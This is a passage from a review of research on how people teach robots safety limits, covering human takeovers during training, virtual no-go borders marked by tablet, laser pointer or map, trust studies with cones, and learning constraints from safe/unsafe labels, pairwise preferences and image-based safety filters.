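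After real people supervised a simulated car for 10,000 steps, the car reached its destination in 76 percent of test drives with the new method and 46 percent with the next best method. People controlled the car for 2,900 steps with the new method and 4,900 with the other. Human drivers succeeded in 95 percent of drives. Cai and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and assumed that people's corrections were right, an assumption that the *Q-OIL* results call into question.

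Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, allow for imperfect corrections. For each takeover, their system stores the person's action and the one the robot had proposed. Training moves the robot toward the first and away from the second, with a strength that varies by situation. For a situation *s*, the target strength is

*β*(*s*) = *σ*(*Q*(*s*, person's action) − *Q*(*s*, robot's current action)),

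where *Q* estimates how likely an action is to lead to success and *σ* converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. As the robot's own action improves, the person's old correction has less influence.

Researchers tested this on a real robot arm, with a person taking over by 3D mouse during training. The table gives success rates after training, when the robot worked alone. SILRI trains a second program to imitate the takeovers and keeps the robot's behavior close to that program's.

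| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |

In a test more relevant to safety, the operator no longer steered the robot toward the goal and only moved it away from unsafe areas, as a worried person at home might. OHP-RL's success rate on the sandbag task fell from 68 to 52 percent, while SILRI's fell from 66 to 30 percent. Takeovers that only avoid danger are therefore less useful for learning the task, but the success rate falls less for a method that compares actions than for one that imitates them.

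Mo and colleagues' approach is weak for safety constraints because *Q* measures success at the task. This worked well on the bell task, where coming in from the side could knock the bell over and cause a failure. But if a robot can deliver tea fastest by passing over a laptop, *Q* may be higher for the robot's own action than for the owner's detour, and the correction will then lose influence. To prevent this, designers would have to count a violation as a failure or store the limit separately.

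### Taking over by hand or by 3D mouse

A person standing next to the robot can also take over by guiding it by hand. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) compared this with using a 3D mouse. With both methods, the operator held down a button to pause the robot's own control. For hand-guiding, the controller turned the force of the operator's hand into motion and capped the speed and acceleration at what the robot could reproduce by itself.

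They trained an arm on four assembly tasks using the same motor controller for both channels. The totals below are the intervention rate summed over all training steps, not counts of separate takeovers.

| Task | Total with 3D mouse | Total with hand-guiding | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 2,690 | 980 | 64% |
| Insert a memory module | 5,205 | 3,325 | 36% |
| Fit a fixture into a tray | 2,026 | 1,342 | 34% |
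| Insert a power connector | 2,920 | 1,327 | 55% |

The finished robots were about equally fast and successful, so hand-guiding seems to have achieved the same result with less intervention. However, one trained operator did all the teaching and knew which channel was in use. The researchers repeated only the memory-module task, with five training runs per channel. Johannsmeier and Narang say their results do not establish that hand-guiding has a general advantage over teleoperation.

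The study also did not involve learning a safety constraint. Hand-guiding is impossible from another room, and the arm's force estimate mixed the operator's push with contact forces. Using an ordinary 3D mouse avoids these problems, but the operator cannot feel the contact.

### Watching one robot or several

HG-DAgger and many later methods require someone to watch the robot continuously. The supervisor has to notice where it is heading and predict, in time to act, whether it will break a limit. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to take over as depending on what the person expects the robot to do, how bad the outcome could be and how much effort a takeover requires. Someone may therefore let an unsafe motion continue because they expect the robot to recover or find taking over too much effort.

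Experience affects when people step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint on the map. Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced people, but their interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot explored compared with leaving it alone. Interventions by the intermediate and experienced groups did help.

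Novices were nonetheless as confident as the experienced operators, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8. The intermediate group averaged 4.2. These averages come from just 19 people, five of them experienced. When the robot failed, it had usually just got stuck, so it was reasonable for the experienced operators to wait to see whether it would recover. Waiting would be dangerous if a robot were carrying boiling water toward a child. Jiang and colleagues also found that most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help.

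A robot's requests for help become more important when one person supervises several robots. Someone who checks three robots in turn, for two seconds each, leaves each robot unwatched for four seconds at a time. In that time, a robot moving at 0.5 meters per second can travel 2 meters, and it can go farther before the person reacts.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have the robot request a takeover when its situation is unfamiliar or it seems likely to fail. They define the burden on the supervisor as

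burden = number of takeovers × (time to switch + time in control).

If the robot makes 12 requests, and each takes the person 5 seconds of switching and 10 seconds of steering, the total burden is 180 seconds. Switching takes the same time however long the takeover lasts, so the method favors fewer, longer takeovers. It returns control to the robot only when the robot's risk of failure is well below the level that triggers a request and its proposed action is close to the person's.

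Ten people used the method to supervise three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. They did 58 percent better on their own task than with the next best method, and the robots did 80 percent better on theirs. People also reported less mental load and frustration. This is good evidence that well-timed requests help a busy supervisor, though every method compared had some way of deciding when to involve a person.

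The way the robot decides when to ask for help is a problem for safety. The supervisor chooses how often it should ask, such as in 1 percent of time steps, and the robot sets its thresholds so that it asks in roughly the 1 percent of situations it finds most unfamiliar or risky. The thresholds therefore depend on how busy the supervisor is, not on how much danger they would accept. Risk here also means the risk of failing the task, so a robot that reliably delivers tea by carrying it over the laptop would have no reason to ask. Hoque and colleagues' requests for help can therefore only supplement a hard safety limit.

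AI systems are starting to do some of this watching. *UniIntervene++* trains one to decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control, with a person as backup. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI model supervised a robot's learned control program, and failures came mainly after the model intervened. The model had intervened in all 11 tasks that the robot completed alone but failed under supervision. In three of them, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again.

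## Marking forbidden areas with gestures, pointers, cones and maps

A takeover marks only one point, but a person who already knows which part of a room is off limits can mark its whole edge before the robot goes there. They might put cones around a rug, trace its outline with a laser pointer or tap its corners on a screen. Owners of some robot vacuums do something similar when they lay magnetic strips on the floor. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from Dennis Sprute, Klaus Tönnies and Matthias König, computer scientists in Germany who call the marked edge a virtual border.

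### From marked points to forbidden cells

A mobile robot usually navigates with an occupancy grid, a floor plan divided into small cells. Each cell holds the probability that something occupies that part of the floor. To keep a robot off a rug, software can set the rug's cells to "occupied", and the robot will plan its path around the rug as it would around a wall.

Sprute, Tönnies and König (2017), in *Virtual Borders*, describe how to do this with a tablet that has a depth camera:

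1. The user points the tablet at a corner of the rug and selects it. The camera measures the distance to the floor at that spot, which gives the corner's position relative to the tablet.
2. The software converts this position into a position on the robot's map. To do so, it needs to know where the tablet is in the room and how the tablet's own 3D map lines up with the robot's floor plan.
3. It joins the selected points with straight lines. If the last point meets the first, they form a closed polygon. Otherwise, the software extends both ends in straight lines to the edges of the map, so a short line across a doorway can close off a whole room.
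4. The user selects one more point, called the seed point, on the forbidden side of the border.
5. The software finds the set *A* of all cells that connect to the seed point without crossing the border, and changes the map *M* as follows:

*M*ₙₑw(*x*, *y*) = *δ* if the cell is in *A*, and *M*ₒₗd(*x*, *y*) otherwise.

For a no-go area, *δ* is 1, and setting it to 0 removes a border. In the doctoral thesis *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace*, Sprute (2020) suggests that a value such as 0.75 could mark an area that the robot should avoid unless it has to go there. This soft constraint would be unsuitable for the top of a staircase. The cells in these studies were 2.5 centimeters wide, so a rug of 2.00 by 1.25 meters covers 80 × 50 = 4,000 of them.

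A virtual border leaves the robot little to interpret, unlike a limit inferred from pushes or demonstrations, because the person marks exactly which part of the floor is off limits. But the border is tied to the map, so if someone moves a rug, the no-go area stays where the rug was. Because a floor plan has no height, a border on it can keep a wheeled robot off a rug but cannot stop a robot from carrying a mug over a laptop.

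### Where errors enter

A marked border can miss the real edge because the person aims badly or because of errors they can't see. The tablet may estimate its own position wrongly as it moves. Its map may also be misaligned with the robot's map, which shifts every border in the home. Sprute and colleagues aligned the two maps by hand, and all the borders they then compared had the same slight rotation. A rotation of 2 degrees moves a border by 17 centimeters at 5 meters from the center of rotation, and the error grows with distance.

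An error in the robot's estimate of its own position also shifts the border it follows. If the estimate is 10 centimeters off when the robot drives past the rug, that border will be 10 centimeters from the one on the map.

Small marking errors can grow when the software extends an open border. Suppose someone marks the last two points 50 centimeters apart, with the final one 5 centimeters too far to the side. The software extends the line through these points, so 2.5 meters farther on it will be 30 centimeters off. It is therefore safer to mark a long border all the way to the wall than to let the software complete it.

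### Leading the robot along the edge

The group's earliest method used the robot's path as the border. Sprute, Rasch and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework for Interactive Teaching of Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots*, had a person hold a 10-centimeter cube with printed patterns in front of the robot's camera. The robot followed the cube and started recording its path when the person showed it a second pattern. The person used a third pattern to end the recording and turn the robot to face the forbidden side. The researchers tested the method on ten borders, five times each. Times ranged from 59 seconds for a 4-meter border to 176 seconds for a 13-meter one.

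They reported an accuracy of 97.9 percent, but this figure is misleading because it is the share of all map cells with the correct value, including those nowhere near the border. Their lab measured 6.1 by 3.5 meters, so a robot that had learned nothing about a 2.00 by 1.25 meter carpet would have scored at least 88 percent.

Their later papers use a stricter measure, the Jaccard index, which considers only the forbidden areas:

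overlap = area inside both borders / area inside at least one of them.

The two borders are the true one and the one the person marked. A robot that learned nothing would score 0. On this measure, the marker method's average fell from 97.9 to 86.6 percent.

*This Far, No Further* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) replaced the cube with a laser pointer. The robot used its camera to find a small, round spot that was redder and brighter than the floor around it, and followed the spot while recording its path. The person switched between modes by flashing the pointer in a simple code or pressing buttons on the robot. One practiced user averaged 84.6 percent overlap. Borders of 4 to 6 meters were less accurate than longer ones because it is hard to steer a robot around a small area.

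Both methods require the robot to drive along the edge of the forbidden area during teaching. This is harmless around a carpet but too dangerous at the top of a staircase. The recorded path follows the robot's center, so a person who keeps the whole robot off a rug will mark an area that is too large by half the robot's width on every side, though this errs on the side of safety.

### Marking corners through a tablet

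With the tablet, people mark the floor directly and the robot doesn't have to move. The screen overlays the robot's map and the new border on the live camera picture, a technique called augmented reality. Sprute and colleagues asked 15 people with little experience of robots to mark a 2.00 by 1.25 meter carpet as forbidden, using all three methods in random order.

| Method | Average overlap | Average time |
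|---|---|---|
| Visual markers | 65.5% | 129 seconds |
| Laser pointer | 66.4% | 112 seconds |
| Augmented-reality tablet | 68.5% | 40 seconds |

The differences in overlap were not significant, but the tablet was about three times as fast. Its speed advantage was probably larger than measured, because timing started at the first border point and excluded the time people spent leading the robot to the carpet.

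A single practiced user did much better with the tablet, averaging 85.3 percent overlap and 27 seconds across ten borders of different shapes. Sprute and colleagues attribute the difference to practice, which may partly explain it. But the thesis describes this user as able to program parts of a robot, and he marked different borders from the carpet's, so it is uncertain whether an ordinary household would reach 85 percent with practice.

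### What an overlap score can hide

An overlap of 68.5 percent is hard to picture, and the score treats errors in both directions alike. The carpet has an area of 2.00 × 1.25 = 2.5 square meters. If someone marks it 5 centimeters too wide on every side, the marked area is 2.10 × 1.35 = 2.835 square meters and contains the whole carpet, so the overlap is

2.5 / 2.835 = 0.88.

If they mark it 5 centimeters too narrow on every side, the marked area is 1.90 × 1.15 = 2.185 square meters, and the overlap is

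2.185 / 2.5 = 0.87.

The scores are almost equal, but the narrow border leaves a 5-centimeter strip unprotected all the way around. A third person might mark a border of the right size but place it 5 centimeters too far along the carpet's length. The overlap is 1.95 / 2.05 = 0.95, the best score of the three, although a 5-centimeter strip at one end of the carpet is unprotected.

For a safety constraint, a better measure is the share of the truly forbidden area that lies inside the marked border. The wide border scores 100 percent, the shifted one 97.5 percent and the narrow one 87 percent. Forbidding the entire room would also score 100 percent, so studies also need to report how much harmless floor the border encloses.

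By the same arithmetic, a person would get an overlap of 68.5 percent by marking the carpet's border about 16 centimeters too far out or 13 centimeters too far in on every side. Real errors are usually a mixture of shifts, rotations and misplaced corners, but they are evidently larger than a few centimeters. That is accurate enough to keep a vacuum cleaner off most of a carpet. Near a staircase, the person should mark the border well back from the edge, or the software should add a margin. A margin equal to the average error would be too small for people who aim worse than average.

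### Drawing on a map

Someone can also draw a no-go area on the robot's floor plan without looking at the room. *A Study on Different User Interfaces for Teaching Virtual Borders* (2019) compared this method with visual markers, the laser pointer and the augmented-reality tablet in a study with 25 people. The tablet gave the best results overall.

Sprute gives detailed results for three of the four methods. When participants could name more than one favorite, all 25 named the augmented-reality tablet, 9 the laser pointer and 3 the map. They found all three about equally easy to learn. The map's lowest rating was for feedback, at 2.92 out of 5, compared with 4.52 for augmented reality. Sprute suggests that people could not tell whether the line they had drawn on the map was in the right place in the room.

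A separate test supports this explanation. One group of 15 people used the map and the augmented-reality tablet, and another 15 used the laser pointer. The last two columns of the table show the error, equal on every side, that would produce each average overlap on the carpet.

| Method | Average overlap | Standard deviation | Equivalent error if too wide | Equivalent error if too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
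| Drawing on a map | 57.3% | 16.9 points | 25 cm | 19 cm |
| Augmented-reality tablet | 73.7% | 5.1 points | 13 cm | 11 cm |
| Laser pointer | 77.3% | 3.0 points | 11 cm | 9 cm |

The standard deviation may matter more than the average, because with the map some people's borders were far worse than others', and a household cannot tell whether its own border is one of the bad ones.

Drawing a border on a map is quick even when the border is long. In tests with one user, each additional meter of border added 0.1 seconds with the map, 2.9 seconds with augmented reality and 9.2 seconds with the laser pointer.

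People also had to close off a room by marking a line across a 70-centimeter doorway. The average overlap was 98.2 percent with augmented reality and 97.1 percent with the laser pointer. The room had an area of about 8 square meters, so misplacing the line by 10 centimeters changes the forbidden area by only 0.07 square meters, or less than 1 percent. The overlap score is therefore a poor measure of how precisely people placed the line, which would matter if there were a step just beyond the door.

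### Adding cameras to the room

The laser pointer was accurate but slow because the robot had to follow the spot at no more than 0.2 meters per second. In *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment*, Sprute, Tönnies and König (2019) added three ceiling cameras that could also detect the spot, so a person could draw on the floor without waiting for the robot. When a ceiling camera detected the spot, the robot drove over by itself to cover places the cameras couldn't see, such as under a table. A screen in the room showed the resulting map.

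Different cameras can record the same laser spot in slightly different places, and reflections can look like laser spots. The software therefore groups nearby detections and keeps only the largest suitable group. It then replaces detections within 10 centimeters of each other with their average, and joins the remaining points into a line.

In a test with 15 people, the extra equipment made marking 2.2 to 2.8 times faster than with the robot's camera alone. The median overlap for the carpet rose from 0.78 to 0.86, equivalent to an error of about 6 centimeters on every side. When people marked a corner of the room for cleaning, the median overlap fell slightly, from 0.91 to 0.88. Fourteen of the 15 felt that the extra equipment helped. The results are good, but they require cameras on the ceiling of the home, which is a drawback because one of the main reasons for closing off a room is to keep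 a robot's camera out of it.

### Forbidding the wrong side

In these tests, some people drew a border and then put the seed point on the wrong side, which forbids the area where the robot should work and permits the one it should avoid. These were the most serious mistakes, and they were unrelated to precision.

People most often selected the wrong point when marking out a dirty corner for the robot to clean. To exclude a carpet, a person selects a point on the carpet. But to confine the robot to a corner, they have to select a point outside the corner, because the rest of the room is the forbidden area. Some people selected the corner instead, because that was the area they had in mind.

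In the thesis, 15 people tried each method on three areas, for a total of 45 attempts per method. They completed 44 attempts correctly with the augmented-reality tablet and 41 with each of the other two methods. Misplaced seed points caused most of the failures. Sprute and colleagues report that 8 of 90 attempts failed in the ceiling-camera study, equally often with and without the cameras, and always because of the seed point.

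An error rate of 2 to 9 percent is high for a mistake that reverses a safety limit. Some people noticed the mistake themselves, but only after the experiment. Software could make it less likely by displaying the question "Where may the robot not go?", shading the forbidden side and requiring the person to confirm it. It could also require a second confirmation if the border would forbid most of the home.

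### Cones, feedback and trust

In *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust*, Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues (2021) studied whether people rely on a border they have marked. The 30 participants, most of them students, were tested at a college in Memphis. They marked areas by placing four plastic cones on the floor, selecting four points on a map, or placing four virtual cones through a smartphone screen. For each method, half of the participants received feedback. After they placed the plastic cones, the robot drove around the room for about 12 seconds, avoiding the area. The map showed the area shaded in red, and the smartphone showed a virtual fence.

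The researchers measured people's trust in the robot by asking them about it and by observing their behavior. They gave participants a rickety table holding a fragile object and told them the object might break if the robot bumped into it. Someone who trusts the robot can put the table close to the edge of the no-go area, or mark only a small area around it. Participants also placed durable and fragile objects on tables at different distances from the edge. They put the fragile ones on the nearer table less often, so the measure seems to reflect concern about the robot.

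Sixty percent of participants preferred augmented reality for marking the area, 23 percent the map and 17 percent the cones. But 73 percent found the cones extremely easy to use, compared with 53 percent for augmented reality and 23 percent for the map, so ease of use was evidently not all that mattered to them. The researchers acknowledge that novelty may have made augmented reality more popular.

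For feedback, 73 percent of people preferred to see the robot drive around the area. When people could choose any combination, 40 percent chose to mark the area with augmented reality and then watch the robot drive, making this the most popular choice. Hudspeth and colleagues also report that everyone who chose to mark the area on the map wanted to see the robot drive afterward.

Shading on a map doesn't show whether the map is aligned with the room. A virtual fence can also look correct when the robot's border is wrong, because the screen draws the fence at the points the person selected. To catch the error, the person would have to notice that the walls on the robot's map don't line up with the real walls. Having the robot drive around the area tests everything together, including the robot's estimate of its own position. However, it only tests the sides the robot passes, so the advice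 to have the robot approach from several directions applies here too.

Feedback did not simply increase trust. The table below compares people who saw feedback with those who did not. Distance is how far the fragile table was from the edge when people marked the area themselves, so a larger distance or area indicates less trust.

| Method and feedback | Trust rating out of 5 | Distance to edge | Area marked |
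|---|---|---|---|
| Cones, robot drives around | 4.5 with, 4.1 without | 34 cm with, 24 cm without | 1.45 m² with, 0.93 m² without |
| Augmented reality, virtual fence | 4.3 with, 4.2 without | 20 cm with, 23 cm without | 1.08 m² with, 1.22 m² without |
| Map, red shading | 4.1 with, 4.4 without | 35 cm with, 29 cm without | 1.96 m² with, 1.87 m² without |

After watching the robot drive, people said they trusted it more but left it a wider margin. Across all the measures, including the ratings, the shaded map lowered trust on nine and raised it on three. Watching the robot drive lowered it on six and raised it on four, and the virtual fence lowered it on two and raised it on seven. Hudspeth and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a robot than it can do and unconsciously lower their expectations when they see it move.

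These comparisons are weak evidence, because only five people used each combination of method and feedback in each task, and few of the differences were statistically significant. Lower trust is also not necessarily bad. If seeing the robot move leads people to leave an extra 10 centimeters around a fragile object, the object is safer.

Hudspeth and colleagues measured trust and preference, not whether the robot obeyed. They told participants that the robot knew where the cones or map points were, so the study did not test how reliably a robot can detect cones or what it does after someone moves one. The study also covered only people's first encounter with the robot, in a staged lounge where nothing belonged to them.

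### Pointing with a bare hand

Pointing at the floor needs no tablet or cones, but small errors in angle become large errors in distance. If the line along a person's arm starts at height *h* and slopes down at an angle *a*, it meets the floor at a distance of

*d* = *h* / tan *a*.

If *h* is 1.5 meters and the system reads the angle as 2 degrees too shallow, the marked point will be about 8 centimeters too far away when the person points at a spot 1 meter away, 28 centimeters at 3 meters, and 72 centimeters at 5 meters. A person marking a no-go area by hand will therefore be more accurate if they walk up to each corner than if they point from across the room.

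*AR Point&Click* (Gu, Croft and Cosgun, 2022) measured how accurately people can send a robot to a place by pointing. Eighteen participants wore an augmented-reality headset that tracked their hands. They pointed at the floor and pinched their thumb and index finger together to place a virtual flag, which they could then adjust. The robot ended up an average of 13.7 centimeters from the target, significantly closer than when people chose the spot on a tablet map. Having the robot follow the person to the target was about as accurate as pointing. Twelve of the 18 participants included pointing among their preferred methods.

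This is encouraging but probably gives too favorable a picture of bare-handed pointing. The flag let people see and fix their mistakes, which they could not do if the robot simply tracked their pointing with an onboard camera. All but one participant had experience with robotics, and the researchers repeated 6 of the 54 trials because the software crashed. On the other hand, the 13.7 centimeters include the robot's own errors in reaching the spot. The participants were choosing destinations, where an error of 14 centimeters rarely matters. The same error might matter for a no-go area if it put the border too close to a staircase.

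Sprute and colleagues chose a laser pointer partly because they expected hand gestures to be less accurate. They did not test this, but it is plausible because people can see the laser spot and correct their aim.

A robot has to recognize a gesture that means "stop" or "keep away", such as a raised palm, every time without mistaking a wave for a command, though it does not need to work out an exact place. None of the studies above measured either kind of error. Results from steering a robot arm with hand movements would not show that a stop gesture is reliable enough, since a person who signals "stop" may have no time to repeat a misread gesture. Until a robot's makers can show how often it misses the signal, a stop gesture should only supplement a physical stop button.

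The evidence for factories is also limited. All these studies used wheeled robots in laboratories or staged rooms, usually with one person marking one area at a time. A factory floor has moving vehicles, changing layouts and several people who might edit the same map. Errors of 10 to 15 centimeters may be tolerable if the border has a generous margin, but these studies cannot show whether a virtual border is reliable enough to protect a worker.

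## Labelling situations as safe or unsafe on a screen

People can teach a robot limits that they couldn't trace on a floor by labelling recorded or simulated motions as safe or unsafe. For example, most people would recognize in a recording when a robot is carrying a full mug too fast.

### Judging a motion safe or unsafe

The simplest label is a yes-or-no answer about one recording. In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people label 249 runs of a simulated kitchen robot, using views from four cameras. For each run, the dataset stores whether the task succeeded, whether the motion was safe, what kind of hazard occurred and the frame in which it began. It records safety separately from success because an arm can drop a cup that still lands in the right place.

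The starting frame is useful because a label on a whole clip, like a takeover, does not show whether the problem was the laptop, the tilt or the speed.

Software turns the labels into a limit by fitting a classifier, which finds the boundary that best separates safe examples from unsafe ones. Suppose a person labels clips in which a mug passes 10 and 20 centimeters from a laptop as unsafe, and clips at 35 and 50 centimeters as safe. Any minimum distance between 20 and 35 centimeters fits these labels, so the cautious choice is 35. Labelling a clip at 27 centimeters would narrow this range, but labelling another at 50 would not.

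Learning from video is much harder than learning from a measured distance. Kim and colleagues trained AI models that interpret images and text on 975 other recordings, then tested them on the 249 runs. The best model judged 74.7 percent of the runs correctly, but a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 66.7 percent, because two thirds of the runs were safe. Its scores imply that the model missed 41 of the 83 unsafe runs, even though it was given frames from around the moment of danger. This model could not replace a human supervisor, though newer ones may do better.

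### Choosing between two motions

People can also compare two motions and pick the better one. In the user study in *CRED* (2026), participants saw each motion as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene. The system stores the motions and answers, then looks for a way of scoring motions that explains people's choices.

Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which is also behind the formula that Bobu and colleagues applied to feature traces. If motion A has score *a* and motion B has score *b*, the probability that a person chooses A is

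P(A) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

If two motions have equal scores, the person has a 50 percent chance of choosing each. The person chooses motion A 88 percent of the time if its score is higher by 2, and 98 percent of the time if it is higher by 4. To fit the scores, software adjusts the weights on the robot's features until the recorded choices are as likely as possible.

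A choice between two motions depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Choices can therefore rank motions but cannot show which scores count as safe. Someone who has to choose between a robot carrying boiling water over a laptop and one carrying it over a child will pick the laptop, even if carrying it over the laptop is also unacceptable.

A person's choice between two motions also depends on both safety and success at the task. Suppose a person values getting their tea at 5 points and subtracts 3 if the mug passes over the laptop. Motion A delivers the tea over the laptop and scores 2. Motion B stays clear of the laptop but stops halfway and scores 0. The person will choose motion A 88 percent of the time, and the robot may conclude that passing over laptops is safe. If the person subtracted 10 points, they would choose motion A less than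 1 percent of the time.

### Asking about safety separately

One solution is to ask both which motion does the task better and whether each motion is safe. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, tested this with simulated cars at an intersection and on a U-turn. They collected the two kinds of answer in separate sessions so that one would not influence the other. In another session, they asked which motion was better overall.

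Their method trains the driving program directly and does not produce an explicit limit. For each clip, it calculates

P(correct label) = 1 / (1 + e^−*y*(*ψ* − *z*)),

where *y* is 1 for a safe clip and −1 for an unsafe one. The value *ψ* measures how much more likely the new program is to drive that way than the original program, and *z* is the average of *ψ* over all clips. Training follows people's choices about the task while keeping the average of P above a threshold *δ*. In a simulated drone task, raising *δ* from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced violations from 2.21 times the permitted amount to 0.72 times. But because the requirement is only an average, the program can meet it and still get some unsafe clips wrong.

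In the driving tests, raters who did not know which training method had been used judged 85 percent of drives safe after training with separate questions and 77 percent after training with overall choices. With 60 drives per method, the difference was only five drives and could easily be due to chance. The separate questions also gave the program more information.

In simulation, Gong and colleagues tried discarding every choice in which an unsafe motion won, along with pairs in which both motions were unsafe, and the program failed to learn safe behavior.

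The method also needs many labels. Across eight simulated tasks, average violations were twice the permitted amount with 100 labeled pairs, slightly above it with 500, and below it with 2,000. A manufacturer could label 2,000 pairs, but a household probably would not.

### Finding what a crowd agrees on

If a manufacturer collects choices from many people, those people will have different goals but may agree about safety. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to learn what people agree on without asking about safety separately. They assume that each person's score for a motion is the sum of a personal part and a shared part, which subtracts *K* points for every unsafe step.

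If a motion has *L* steps and no step can add or subtract more than *M* points for personal reasons, the personal parts of two motions' scores can differ by at most 2*LM*. When *K* is larger than that, everyone prefers any safe motion to any unsafe one. With 50 steps and at most 1 personal point either way per step, *K* must exceed 100. Lin and Brown prove that a score fitted to unlimited choices from such people will also rank every safe motion above every unsafe one.

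However, the fitted score will also include people's goals. If most of the crowd likes fast robots, it will reward speed, even when the robot has a job it should do slowly. Lin and Brown therefore use each person's choices to infer what kind of goals they have, and train a skill for each kind. On a new task, another program switches between these skills to do the task as well as possible. Since every skill should avoid what everyone considers unsafe, the combination should avoid it too.

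The tests used six simulated environments with forbidden areas or speed limits. In the table, a task score of 1 matches that of a method given the true limits, and a violation score of 1 matches that of a method without safety constraints.

| Training method | Task score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task only, ignoring safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task plus a score fitted to the crowd's choices, weighted equally | 0.82 | 0.05 |
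| Combining skills learned from the crowd | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Task plus a score fitted to choices about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |

Combining skills worked better than adding one score for the whole crowd, but asking people to choose based on safety alone worked best. This suggests that the skill method is mainly useful for existing data in which people mixed safety with another consideration. Designers who can still choose the question should ask about safety directly.

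A program generated all the choices in these tests from known scores, so no people took part. When Lin and Brown flipped some answers at random, violations increased but task performance hardly changed. Someone who judged such a robot by its task performance would not notice that its safety training had gone wrong.

### Sorting motions by severity

Another way to separate safety from the task is to tell the robot in advance how to score the task. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) does this, then infers constraints from whatever the task score cannot explain. A person sorts motions into groups such as good, bad and very bad. Sorting takes less work than comparing every pair. Three groups of 60 motions give the robot 3 × 60 × 60 = 10,800 comparisons from 180 judgements.

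Each possible constraint has an on-off switch and a penalty. The software repeatedly flips one switch or changes one penalty at random. It keeps any change that makes the person's ranking more likely, and occasionally keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

The standard choice model does not record how much worse one motion is than another, so brushing a curtain and hitting a child could end up with similar penalties. Papadimitriou and Brown add a margin *m*:

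P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* − *m*)).

With a margin of 2, a score difference of 2 gives a probability of only 50 percent, and it takes a difference of 4 to reach 88 percent, so a larger margin pushes the fitted scores further apart. The person only has to say roughly how the gaps compare, for example that the gap between bad and very bad is four times the gap between good and bad.

In a simulated navigation task, the method identified both forbidden zones without margins, and adding margins brought its penalty estimates closer to the true values of 10 and 100. In another simulation, a running robot was supposed to stop before position 8. The method's typical error in locating this boundary was about 0.3, compared with 8.4 for a method that learned from unlabeled demonstrations. This shows the value of labeled bad examples, which the other method lacked. But trained programs produced all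 the motions, and the tests did not measure how consistently people would label them. The constraints are also soft, so a robot could still incur a penalty of 100 for a large enough gain.

### Showing the robot an outcome to avoid

A user who already knows what must not happen can show the robot an image of it. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter that takes such an image while the robot is in use, so the user can change the safety constraint without retraining the robot.

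The robot learns a world model, which compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how commands will change those numbers. A second network converts these lists so that images of similar failures get similar values. The robot then practices inside the world model, treating random images from its training data as outcomes to avoid, and learns to estimate how close it will come to such an outcome even if it does its best to stay away. When a user supplies an image of an outcome to avoid, the filter takes over if the next command would bring that estimate past a threshold.

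To set the threshold, the researchers collect pairs of images that should count as the same failure and sort them from most to least similar. They pick one pair by the same rule as in the warning system based on emergency stops, and use its similarity as the threshold. The filter should then recognize a fraction 1 − *α* of such pairs. With 99 pairs, an *α* of 0.1 selects the 90th pair and 0.01 selects the 99th. The images in the 99th pair are less alike, so with that threshold the robot treats more situations as failures and keeps farther away.

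Agrawal and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings and set the threshold with 4,000 labeled images and an *α* of 0.1. The user's image showed objects in a forbidden area of the table. The researchers recorded 30 attempts to sweep the chocolates close to such areas, then replayed the commands with the filter on. The chocolates were within the minimum permitted distance less than 2 percent of the time.

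For comparison, the researchers trained three ordinary filters, each for one fixed region. When the image showed a place between two of these regions, none of the three detected the danger, but AnySafe did. In a separate test with 15 sweeps for each setting, both values of *α* kept the chocolates out of the forbidden region, with a wider margin at 0.01.

These are good results for a limit set with a single picture. But the threshold only guarantees how often the system recognizes similar images, and the robot can still misjudge where its motion will lead. In a simulated driving test, the car entered the forbidden area in 8 to 12 percent of runs, depending on the threshold, even though it started from positions where it could have stayed safe.

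The system also has to pick out the part of the picture that matters. In the sweeping test, the researchers trained it to compare the positions of objects, so it would not learn a limit on tilt from a picture of a tipped mug. Agrawal and colleagues note that the method works only with images like those in the world model's training data, and that learning what counts as similar requires many labels. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses phrases such as "avoid the wine bottle" instead of images, making it clearer which object the user means.

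### Volunteered and requested feedback

A robot can ask for labels at set times, or people can give them whenever they want. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in a virtual-reality workshop. Participants sorted objects from crates while a humanoid robot brought and removed the crates, crossing paths with two other robots. A feedback window asked whether the robot had kept enough distance from others, and participants answered with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group opened the window whenever they liked. For the other group, it appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

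| | Volunteered | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 21 |
| Average answers per person | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Average share of thumbs-up answers | 78% | 93% |

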